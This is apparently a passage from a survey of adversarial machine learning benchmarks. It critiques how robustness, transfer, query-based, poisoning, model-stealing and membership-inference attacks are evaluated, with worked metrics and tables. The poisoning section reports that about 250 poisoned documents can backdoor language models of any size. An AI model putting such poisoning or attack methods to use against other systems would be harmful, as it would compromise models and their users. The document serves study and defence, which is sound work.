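A ranking by robust accuracy also doesn't show how much less accurate robust models are than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared each entry's accuracy on these images with that of an ordinary network of the same design, or of a similar design if no figure existed. The average loss was 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.5 points for CIFAR-100. For exact matches alone, the losses were 7.9 and 14.0 points. MeanSparse labels 93.60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary classifier. RobustBench lists robust accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images for every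 entry, but not the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design.

### The same attack in different software

Two teams that name the same attack may run different code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, collected from public libraries and the attacks' developers. It tests them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with the same maximum number of queries. Limiting iterations instead would have been unfair, because some attacks make several queries per iteration.

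Their score, called local optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any of the attacks achieved. For each image, the researchers take the smallest successful change found by any implementation. Together these changes give a curve of accuracy against budget for an imaginary best attack, a\*. If ρ is the network's ordinary accuracy, ε₀ the budget at which a\* reduces accuracy to zero, and A the area under an attack's curve up to ε₀, then

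$$\text{local optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{a^*}}$$

Suppose a network has 90% accuracy and a\* reduces it to zero at a budget of 10, so the full rectangle has an area of 9. If the area is 3 for a\* and 4.5 for another attack, the other attack scores (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. An attack that never succeeds scores zero. The score is relative to the attacks already tested, so adding a stronger attack can lower the scores of the others.

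Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that, on CIFAR-10, the version of APGD in the AdvLib library had an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the widely used ART library had 26%. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. AutoAttack runs APGD twice, so a researcher who tested a new defence with the weaker version and compared the result with RobustBench scores could greatly overrate the defence.

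They also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. Many implementations return the last image the attack produced instead of the best one, so the benchmark records the best image itself. RobustBench avoids most of these problems by running a single version of AutoAttack on every entry, but they remain for papers that report their own tests.

### Have defences overfitted to AutoAttack?

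Developers can overfit defenses to a fixed test. They can keep the variants that score well under AutoAttack, including some that do so only because they happen to defeat its search methods.

MeanSparse (Amini et al.) may be an example. It modifies a trained network by suppressing small variations in its internal features. The designs and the nearly identical accuracies on unaltered images suggest that Amini et al. started from two networks already on the leaderboard, one of them by Bartoldson and colleagues. If so, the modification raised that network's AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduces the modified version's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original's score. The other pair looks similar, with 71.07% for the original and 68.94% for the modified version. The comparison could be unfair to MeanSparse, though, because nobody may have tried the stronger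 attack on the originals.

Evidence from other defences also suggests that AutoAttack can be improved on. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The count doesn't measure the size of each lead, which could be only a few images.

Other comparisons suggest that the problem is small for ordinary adversarial training. For the top three entries in 2021, the developers had added another attack to AutoAttack, which lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. This check is weak because the added attack also follows gradients towards chosen wrong classes. The 2026 ensembles of minimum-norm attacks are a stronger check, and they revealed no large hidden weakness at the standard ℓ∞ budgets.

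Most of the progress since 2020 has also come with more data, which is unlikely to fool one particular attack. So the rise from 44% to 74% is mostly real for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. A defence with an unusual component deserves more suspicion, even if it satisfies RobustBench's entry rules.

### Fog and the limits of one perturbation type

Even a perfect measurement of ℓ∞ robustness is a poor guide to how a model handles some other changes to an image. One example in RobustBench's documentation uses 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs covered in artificial fog, which is applied at the highest of five severity levels and isn't chosen to deceive a particular network.

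| Network | Under AutoAttack, 8/255 | In heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00% | 74.4% |
| Engstrom et al. | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| Rice et al. | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| Carmon et al. | 59.53% | 31.1% |

The ordinary network does about twice as well in fog as the best of the three robust networks. Of those three, the one that scores lowest under attack does best in fog. One likely reason is that fog lowers contrast across the whole image, while adversarial training mainly teaches a network to ignore small changes to individual pixels.

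Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which Croce and colleagues note does help on average across all the corruptions in the collection. The average hides the result for fog, but a reader who saw only the fog result would wrongly conclude that adversarial training makes networks worse at handling corrupted images in general.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that, in a simple statistical setting, increasing robustness to one type of perturbation necessarily reduces robustness to another. Their result covers perturbations limited by different norms as well as spatial perturbations, which move parts of the image.

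The simplified image from the discussion of the 8/255 budget can illustrate the idea. It has one strong feature, which matches the label (+1 or −1) 90% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label. Consider two attackers:

- An ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by 0.06. This is enough to make the weak features look like those of the opposite class, but it hardly affects the strong one.
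- An ℓ1 attacker may make changes that add up to 2. This is enough to flip the strong feature, but it hardly affects the average of the weak ones.

Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker alters an image labelled +1. The strong feature usually still points to +1, while the weak ones now point to −1. If the ℓ1 attacker alters an image labelled −1 by flipping its strong feature, the result has the same pattern: strong feature usually +1, weak features −1. The two kinds of altered image are statistically identical but have opposite labels, so every correct answer on one kind costs a wrong answer on the other. The same holds with the labels swapped. For any classifier, then,

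$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty + \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 \;\le\; 100\%$$

A classifier that relies on the strong feature has 90% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attacker but 0% against the ℓ1 attacker. One that averages the weak features has more than 99% accuracy against the ℓ1 attacker but almost 0% against the ℓ∞ attacker. No classifier can do better than 50% against both.

Real images need not behave this way, but Tramèr and Boneh found similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. An MNIST network they trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together reached only 50% robust accuracy. They attribute part of this low accuracy to gradient masking, in which training hides useful gradients instead of making the network robust, so the figure overstates the unavoidable conflict between the three kinds of robustness.

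### Averages and worst cases

If a benchmark includes several kinds of attack, its designers have to decide how to combine the results. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per network. Three types limit the change by the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The other six shift colours, move pixels slightly, warp the image, alter its JPEG compression in two ways, or limit the change by LPIPS, a distance meant to match human perception.

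Some of these attacks are much harder to resist than others, so the researchers divide a network's accuracy under each attack P by the accuracy of a small reference network trained against that same attack:

$$\text{average score} = 100\cdot\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(P)}{\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}(P)} \qquad\quad \text{worst-case score} = 100\cdot\min_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(P)}{\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}(P)}$$

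The two scores put different defences on top. The table gives each defence's score, with its accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

| Rank | By average | By worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Madaan et al., extra data: 67.76 (88.87%) | Dai et al.: 3.30 (72.47%) |
| 2 | Rebuffi et al., trained for ℓ2: 65.44 (91.79%) | Laidlaw et al.: 3.04 (71.58%) |
| 3 | Madaan et al.: 63.54 (81.45%) | Jin and Rinard: 2.47 (72.14%) |

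The three with the highest worst-case scores rank fourth to sixth by average and have the lowest ordinary accuracies of all 16. The leader by average has a worst-case score of at most 2.47. The average suits changes such as fog, which nobody chooses in order to cause an error, while the worst case suits an attacker who can choose the method.

Dai and colleagues point out that every defence does worse than random guessing in its worst case. A score of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, while guessing among ten classes gives 10%. This also shows a weakness of the measure, because a program that answered "horse" for every picture would be right 10% of the time under any attack. Its worst-case score would be at least 10, well ahead of every defence. The benchmark's rules exclude such a program because its gradients are zero. Still, the difference between scores of 2.47 and 3.30 is little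 help in judging which defence is more useful.

In another respect, the worst-case score is too lenient. It is the model's accuracy under the single attack that lowers accuracy most over the whole test set, whereas AutoAttack counts the model as failing on an image if any of its attacks succeeds.

Some of the methods that raised scores on the ℓ∞ leaderboard did not help here. Dai and colleagues trained additional networks to resist LPIPS attacks, changing one factor at a time. Adding a million synthetic images improved the average score but barely changed the worst-case score. Smaller networks generally did better than larger ones. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became more vulnerable to warped images.

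Talluri's 2026 study applies the same idea to ten networks from the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, using ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, spatial and semantic changes. Compared with their ℓ∞ results, the networks lost 12.3 points on average across the types and 23.5 points under the worst type, which was ℓ1 for every network. The gap between the average and the worst case is therefore 11.2 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 23.5.

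There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. Three of the ten networks have scores that belong to other entries on RobustBench, and the ℓ∞ budgets go up to 0.3, more than nine times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The general finding, that networks trained for one norm are weaker under others, agrees with earlier work.

The ten networks average about 64% on Talluri's list, so a loss of 23.5 points would leave roughly 40% in the worst case. Dai and colleagues found worst-case results of at most 3.3%. They tested different networks, but they also included more types of attack at more strengths. Adding an attack to a list can lower the worst-case result but never raise it, so two worst-case scores are comparable only if they come from the same list of attacks.

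## Standard scenarios for black-box, poisoning and privacy attacks

RobustBench fixes every field of its white-box scenarios. Researchers who study other attacks also reuse each other's datasets and limits, but they usually leave at least one important field open.

| Attack family | Usual data | Usual limits | Least settled field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 1,000 ImageNet-like images | ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, ten steps | Attacker knowledge: how closely the attacker's own model resembles the victim |
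| Query-based | 1,000 ImageNet images | ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 or ℓ2 budget of 5; 10,000 queries | Metric: what counts as a success |
| Poisoning and backdoors | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% to 10% of the training images | Model type: how the victim trains its network |
| Model stealing | CIFAR-10 | From under 10,000 to over a million queries | Attacker knowledge: data, outputs and network design |
| Membership inference | Random halves of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | False-positive rate of 0.1% or less | Dataset: for language models, which texts are non-members |

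### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial images on their own model, called a surrogate, and sends them to a victim model they have never queried. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review more than 100 such attacks and test them in the usual scenario, which has 1,000 ImageNet-like images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Untargeted attacks take ten steps of 1.6/255, and targeted attacks take 300 steps. The surrogate is normally a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, and the victims are twelve other networks and defences.

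Attacks that do well on the surrogate can transfer badly. The basic iterative attack fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of the images but the twelve victims on an average of only 21.7%. A single-step attack fooled the surrogate on just 49.2% but the victims on 28.7%. Taking many small steps tends to overfit the images to the surrogate. Momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients at each step, reduces this problem and raised the iterative attack's average on the victims to 33.1%.

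The images come from a competition that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that they collected new images so that entrants were unlikely to have overfitted to them. They gave entrants 1,000 images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final. They drew the budget for each batch of 100 images at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The later convention therefore combines the competition's development images with its largest budget.

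This convention took time to develop. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) still used 5,000 images and all four budgets when it tested its attack on the competition's defences. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) uses the 1,000 images at 16/255 and justifies both by their use in earlier work. The budget is not universal, since *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation* (2023) uses the same competition's images at 8/255.

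The large budget of 16/255 probably stayed in use because it makes transfer easier. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) found that almost all attacks on ordinary networks came close to 100% success with a sufficient budget, but that halving the budget to 8/255 could bring success below 60%. However, 16/255 is four times RobustBench's ImageNet budget and is large enough to change what people see in some images.

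*SCOOTER* (2025), which evaluates attacks with human judges, rejects the images because some have watermarks or look edited and all have been resized to the same dimensions. The images have also been public for nine years, so researchers have had plenty of time to overfit to them. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020) warns that some subsets of ImageNet are much easier or harder to defend than a random selection, which is a risk for any field that relies on one small set.

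Even in a shared scenario, new attacks do not always improve on old ones. Wang and colleagues compared simply averaging the outputs of surrogates with several more elaborate ways of combining them. Averaging had a mean success rate of 66.8%. Three methods that adjust the weights or gradients of the surrogates scored 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%, and a fourth scored 67.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that such methods outperform averaging, but their results hardly support this.

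Their success rate also counts every image the victim mislabels, including any it would have mislabelled without an attack. Replacing the basic iterative attack with a much better one raised success against an ordinary network from 36.5% to 70.8%, but against an adversarially trained one only from 39.7% to 41.9%. The second increase is probably so small because most of that 40% is the network's ordinary error rate.

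The number of steps can also change the ranking. Suya and colleagues compared two targeted attacks. One was slightly ahead after 100 steps, but the other was almost twice as fast and won when both had 30 minutes per batch. They recommend comparing attacks by running time, because a real attacker has no reason to stop after a fixed number of steps.

The least settled question is how much the surrogate may have in common with the victim. In most tests, both have learned from the same dataset. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) varied the overlap for three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. For each task, they collected one set of pictures from Google and another from Bing, then trained surrogates and victims with different sources, network designs and proportions of the two classes. In about 13,000 tests, a mismatch in any of the three noticeably weakened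 the attacks. A success rate from the usual scenario is therefore weak evidence of how an attack would perform against a victim whose training data the attacker cannot match.

### Query-based attacks

A query-based attacker sends altered images to the victim model and uses the model's outputs to refine the alterations. Score-based attacks use the probability the model assigns to each class, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label.

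*Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the random-search method later included in AutoAttack, follows what it calls the standard setup. It attacks three ordinary ImageNet networks on 1,000 validation images, with up to 10,000 queries per image and a budget of 0.05 under ℓ∞ or 5 under ℓ2. The ℓ∞ budget equals 12.75/255, so ImageNet has three conventional ℓ∞ budgets: 4/255 for white-box attacks, 12.75/255 for query-based attacks and 16/255 for transfer attacks.

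Papers usually report the failure rate and the average number of queries. The average covers only successful attacks, which favours methods that fail on difficult images. Against Inception v3, one of the three networks, Square needed an average of 1,100 queries under ℓ2 and SimBA-DCT needed 651. But Square failed on 7.1% of images and SimBA-DCT on 35.5%. On the images where every tested attack succeeded, Square averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647.

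### ZO-ADMM and Square

Papers also differ on what counts as a success. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, reviewed 20 black-box attacks and identified three conditions that a paper may or may not impose:

$$C(x_{adv})\neq y \qquad\qquad q_{adv}\le q \qquad\qquad \|x_{adv}-x\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

For an attack to count as successful, the altered image must get a wrong label, the number of queries used (q_adv) must stay within a limit q, and the change must fit the perturbation budget. If an attack finds a wrong label for all ten test images, but only seven of the changes fit the budget and only five of those stay within the query limit, its success rate is 100% counting labels alone, 70% counting labels and the budget, and 50% counting all three conditions. By Mahmood and Rathbun's count, only two of the 20 papers imposed all three.

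Their main example compares Square with ZO-ADMM, a method that searches for a wrong label while trying to keep the change small. Both attacks are untargeted and the victim is Inception v3. The success rates they give are 92.2% for Square and 100% for ZO-ADMM. The higher rate does not show that ZO-ADMM is the better attack, because they classify Square's successes as requiring both a wrong label and a small enough change, and ZO-ADMM's as requiring only a wrong label.

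The comparison is less simple in the original papers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*, report success rates of 100% for the decision-based version of ZO-ADMM and 98% for the score-based version, which is the one comparable to Square. The decision-based version starts from a picture that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original, so without a limit on distance it counts as successful from the start.

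Zhao and colleagues also set an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 for ImageNet, which Mahmood and Rathbun's classification leaves out. If the score-based results respect that limit, the right comparison is with Square's ℓ∞ result instead of its ℓ2 result. Square then has 99.7% success with 197 queries on average, and ZO-ADMM has 98% with 891. The success rates are too close to separate, because Zhao and colleagues used only 100 images and 98% means two failures, but Square uses far fewer queries. The apparent winner therefore changes once the criteria match, and even a careful survey can misread a paper's criterion.

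### What 164 black-box attacks assume

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, 102 of them from major conferences. The main problem they found is that papers make different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge but compare results as if the assumptions were the same. They sort attacks by whether the attacker can query the victim model, how much information the model returns, how similar the attacker's data is to the victim's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

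This gives 24 combinations, and the survey found no attacks for half of them. Nobody had studied an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the victim's, although Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic case. Only one attack was designed for services that return scores for just the few most likely classes, as many commercial services do.

With 10,000 queries, the best targeted attack that uses only the model's labels succeeds about 20% of the time, while attacks that use all of its scores almost always succeed.

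Unequal knowledge can also make a new attack look better than it is. ODS-RGF uses surrogate models to guide its queries, but its developers compared it with Square, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could, by trying a transfer attack first and then running Square on the images where the transfer attack failed.

| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
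|---|---|---|---|
| Square | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer attack, then Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as plain Square because it has access to surrogate models. It uses them less well than Square with surrogates, a simple combination of older attacks that needs less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF.

### Poisoning and backdoors

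Targeted poisoning usually aims to make the trained network mislabel one particular test image, while a backdoor should work on any image that contains a hidden pattern called the trigger. A backdoor's success rate is therefore a share of test images, and one trained network is enough to test thousands of them. Targeted poisoning normally needs a new training run for each target, so its success rate is the share of training runs in which the attack works.

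CIFAR-10 is the usual dataset for both. Backdoor researchers also often use GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tests attacks and defences on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images poisoned. On CIFAR-10, that is between 50 and 5,000 images.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) examined how earlier papers had tested their attacks and found that success depended heavily on details of the setup. Some papers had trained the victim model without data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly cropping and flipping training images, and adding it could weaken the attack. Success also fell when the victim model's network design differed from the one the attacker had used to prepare the poison. Some attacks meant to be subtle visibly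 altered the images.

Their benchmark tests every attack under the same conditions. Each poisoned image may differ from the original by at most 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and targets are chosen at random over 100 trials. In one setting, the victim retrains only the last layer of a network already trained on other images, using 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 are poisoned. In the other, the victim trains a whole network from scratch on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, of which 500 are poisoned. Several attacks that worked in the first setting almost never worked in the second. An attack that shifts one image's internal features can work when the network's features stay fixed, but training from scratch changes those features.

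With 100 trials, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the benchmark can distinguish only between attacks whose success rates differ substantially. More trials would reduce the margin, but each one requires more training.

Both settings poison 1% of the data, but one has twenty times as many altered images as the other. The fraction may not be the right thing to hold constant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If this holds more widely, a benchmark that fixes the percentage makes attacks on large datasets look harder to resist than they would with a fixed number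 of poisoned examples.

### Model stealing

Model-stealing attackers usually train a substitute on the target model's answers to their queries. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) analysed 47 papers that use this method against image classifiers. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 of them, MNIST in 21 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in MNIST's format, in 18. These counts overlap because many papers use several datasets. The most common target network is ResNet-34, which appears in 20 papers. Six papers don't fully describe the target.

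The shared datasets suggest more comparability than there is. Oliynyk and colleagues divide attacks by three kinds of knowledge:

- The attacker's data may come from the target's own training distribution, from a similar problem or from an unrelated one, or the attacker may have no real data at all.
- The target may return labels, probabilities or explanations of its answers.
- The substitute may have the same design as the target or a different one.

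These make 24 combinations, and the review argues that only attacks within the same combination can be compared fairly. The largest combination has at most 11 papers, less than a quarter of the total, and a quarter of the combinations have none.

Sorting the papers was difficult because few stated a threat model and some did not follow the one they stated. Papers also use the same terms differently. Some call an attack "data-free" only if it uses no real data at any stage, while others also apply the term to attacks that train an image generator on real images and then query the target only with generated ones. Researchers would also disagree on whether an attacker has the original data if the target is trained on half of CIFAR-10 and the attacker gets the other half.

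Three measures of success are common, but none appears in all 47 papers. Accuracy is the share of test images that the substitute labels correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target. If the target mislabels one of ten images, a substitute that makes the same mistake and no others has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A substitute that errs only on a different image also has 90% accuracy, but it disagrees with the target on two images, so its fidelity is 80%.

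The third measure, transferability, is the share of adversarial examples made on the substitute that also fool the target. It depends on how the researchers make those examples. Among 12 papers that report it, the maximum perturbation ranges from 0.01 to 0.9. A limit of 0.9 hardly restricts the attacker, so a high score at that limit is weak evidence that the substitute copies the target well.

The number of queries varies just as much, from below 10,000 to more than a million. Suya and colleagues cite one method that needs at least four million queries for a CIFAR-10 model, or 80 per training image. These numbers are hard to compare because many papers report only the maximum they allowed, not how many queries the attack needed before it stopped improving.

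### Membership inference

In the standard test of membership inference, researchers split a dataset at random, train a model on one part and have the attacker distinguish the records in that part (members) from the rest (non-members). Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017) established this approach in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and several sets of personal records. They tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

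The random split is essential because it ensures that only a record's effect on the model can reveal whether the record is a member. Accuracy reliably above 50% must therefore come from information that the model leaks.

Accuracy is a poor measure of that leak, however. Consider two attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy | Share of flags that are right |
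|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 600 | 400 | 60% | 60% |
| Attack B | 200 | 1 | 60% | 99.5% |

Attack A is little better than guessing for any individual, while attack B identifies 200 people with almost complete certainty. The difference grows when members are rare. With 99,000 non-members instead of 1,000 and the same error rates, only 1.5% of the people attack A flags would be members, compared with 67% for attack B.

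*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. Attack B has a true-positive rate of 20% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This measure needs many non-members, because with only 1,000 of them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single record.

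Their own attack relies on the random split too. The attacker trains many models on random halves of similar data, so that about half of them include the record in question. The attacker then measures how confident each model is in the record's correct label and fits one bell curve to the models that saw the record and another to those that did not. For the victim's confidence φ, after a rescaling that makes the curves fit better, the attacker computes

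$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\varphi;\ \mu_{in},\sigma_{in}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\varphi;\ \mu_{out},\sigma_{out}^2)}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve. A ratio far above 1 means that the victim behaves like a model that was trained on the record. The attack compares each record with its own two curves because some records are easy for every model, and high confidence in an easy record is no evidence that the victim trained on it.

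This scenario does not work well for language models trained on huge amounts of web text. Most researchers cannot afford to retrain such a model many times, and developers often do not publish the training data, so nobody else can split it at random. Researchers have instead looked for texts that the model could not have seen. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, built a test called WikiMIA from Wikipedia articles. The members describe older events, and the non-members describe events from 2023 onwards, after the tested models had finished training.

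Members and non-members now differ in more than membership, so a rule that labels every text mentioning 2023 a non-member would score well without consulting the model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found that simple methods using only the text did better on several published test sets than the best attacks that used the model. High scores on those sets are therefore no evidence that the model leaks anything.

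When researchers restore the random split, most of the attacks' apparent success disappears. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data is public and has a randomly held-out portion. Most attacks barely beat guessing. One reason is that these models are trained on each text only about once, which leaves a fainter trace than the many passes used to train CIFAR-10 models. Another is that web text is repetitive. A held-out article may share long passages with the training data, so even a perfect attacker would have trouble telling whether the model was trained on it.

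Weak attacks could also be part of the explanation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many language models of up to a billion parameters so that they could run the likelihood-ratio attack with proper random splits. The attack did better than guessing, but the leak was modest for models of that size. In practical settings, the AUC (the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member) stayed below 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Repeating the test on the largest models would require training each of them many times.

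## How well standard scenarios match real attackers

In the standard image scenarios, the attacker knows everything about the model but may change each pixel only slightly. Real attackers usually know much less about the model but can change the input much more freely, and many need only simple tricks. The standard scenarios can still be useful for security. Training against unrealistic attacks sometimes protects a model from realistic ones, and at least one large production system was vulnerable to the kind of white-box attack that researchers study.

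### The standard rules

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences study a game unrelated to any specific security problem. They found the same "standard rules" in well over fifty papers. Under these rules, the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it by up to ε in some norm, and wins if the model mislabels it. CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 follows these rules.

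Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A paper that claims to improve security should defend against a plausible attacker and name at least one real system that such an attacker might target.
2. The closest realistic counterpart to the standard rules is an attacker whose changes nobody can notice.
3. No known real attack has to meet that condition.
4. Attackers with more freedom will use it, often in ways that involve no machine learning.
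5. Robustness under the standard rules therefore has no clear relationship to security.

To look for an attack that has to be unnoticeable, they sorted attackers by how freely they can choose the input.

| What the attacker may submit | Example | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | None found | A person comparing it with the original |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | Viewers must still enjoy the match |
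| Any input that does not look suspicious | Getting past face-recognition cameras while guards watch | The face must look real and mostly uncovered |
| Any input with the required content | Spam and malware | The advertisement must be readable, or the program must work |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Nothing except what the attacker can physically make |

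In the boxing example, viewers of the altered video are on the attacker's side and will tolerate obvious cropping. In several other cases, a less noticeable change would help the attacker, for instance by delaying detection, but an attacker who cannot make one can still try a more visible change or a different starting point.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in every norm.

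### Stop signs, malware and unaltered images

Papers on defences often mention an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. This takes no expertise and works in any light, from any angle and against any classifier. Carmakers have to prepare for fallen and missing signs anyway, so a car needs to be safe even when its sign classifier fails. A classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads more ordinary signs might make the car less safe.

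Malware is a better example of a real threat, but it fits the standard rules badly. Some defences assume the attacker starts with a randomly chosen malicious file and changes only a few of the features the detector examines. A malware author can write any program that does the intended damage, and has no reason to change only a few features. Sophisticated authors already produce programs whose code looks different in every copy.

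Under the standard rules, an attacker can win by submitting unmodified images until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on unmodified images. An attacker submitting random CIFAR-10 test images would need about 16 tries on average to fool MeanSparse, one of the most robust networks on RobustBench, and about 200 to fool the best ordinary classifier.

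Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with changes that ignored the budget but left the digit readable. The network's accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle caused a misclassification after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of the network. Mądry and colleagues had not claimed robustness to such changes, so these attacks do not refute their result. But the attacker had to keep the digit readable, and that is the tightest restriction for which Gilmer and colleagues could easily find a real example.

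### Three replies

A defender of the standard rules can argue that robustness to small changes is necessary for security, though not sufficient. An attacker who is allowed to make large changes to an image can usually make small ones too, so a model that fails under the standard rules also fails under looser rules that allow the same changes. Gilmer and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they treat any unnoticeable change as preserving the content.

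A secure image classifier must resist small perturbations, as long as the perturbation budget is too small to alter the true label. Resisting them adds little safety if the attacker has other methods that are just as easy. The requirement does not always hold for malware and network traffic. A small change to the numbers that describe a file may produce a description that no working file could have. No attacker can submit such a file, so a detector does not need to resist the change.

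In a separate part of the paper, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about the test set attack. He argues that the number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The single-step gradient attack produces only one altered version of each image, but most undefended networks misclassify it. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one earlier comparison, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker using the assumed method.

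The standard rules also help researchers label new images easily, because every image close enough to a picture of a horse should also count as a horse. Goodfellow considers work on small changes useful basic research that may later help security. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues intended the rules in their 2014 paper as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. By 2018 this had not happened. The best defences were trained directly on the permitted changes and seemed not to resist other kinds. Later results with fog and other norms mostly support that assessment.

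### What researchers test and what phishers do

Gilmer and colleagues used examples, many of them hypothetical. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence in published research and in industry, where several of them worked. They first reviewed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning or defences against them that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021.

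Of these papers, 63% ran their tests on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion, where real attackers are known to be active. Most (89%) considered only neural networks, and 20% ran experiments on real systems. About a quarter (27%) did not mention cost to the attacker or defender at all. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper may be sound on its own terms, and that the problem is what the papers leave out as a group.

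Real systems can look quite different from a single classifier. Facebook's spam defences, for example, have four layers, which check whether an action is automated, whether the account has legitimate access, whether it behaves like an ordinary user, and finally whether the content breaks the rules. Research papers usually attack only the last layer. A standard query-based attack would have trouble reaching it, because the first layer is designed to block repeated automated requests. A blocked attacker usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and so learns much less than from the label or score that a benchmark returns.

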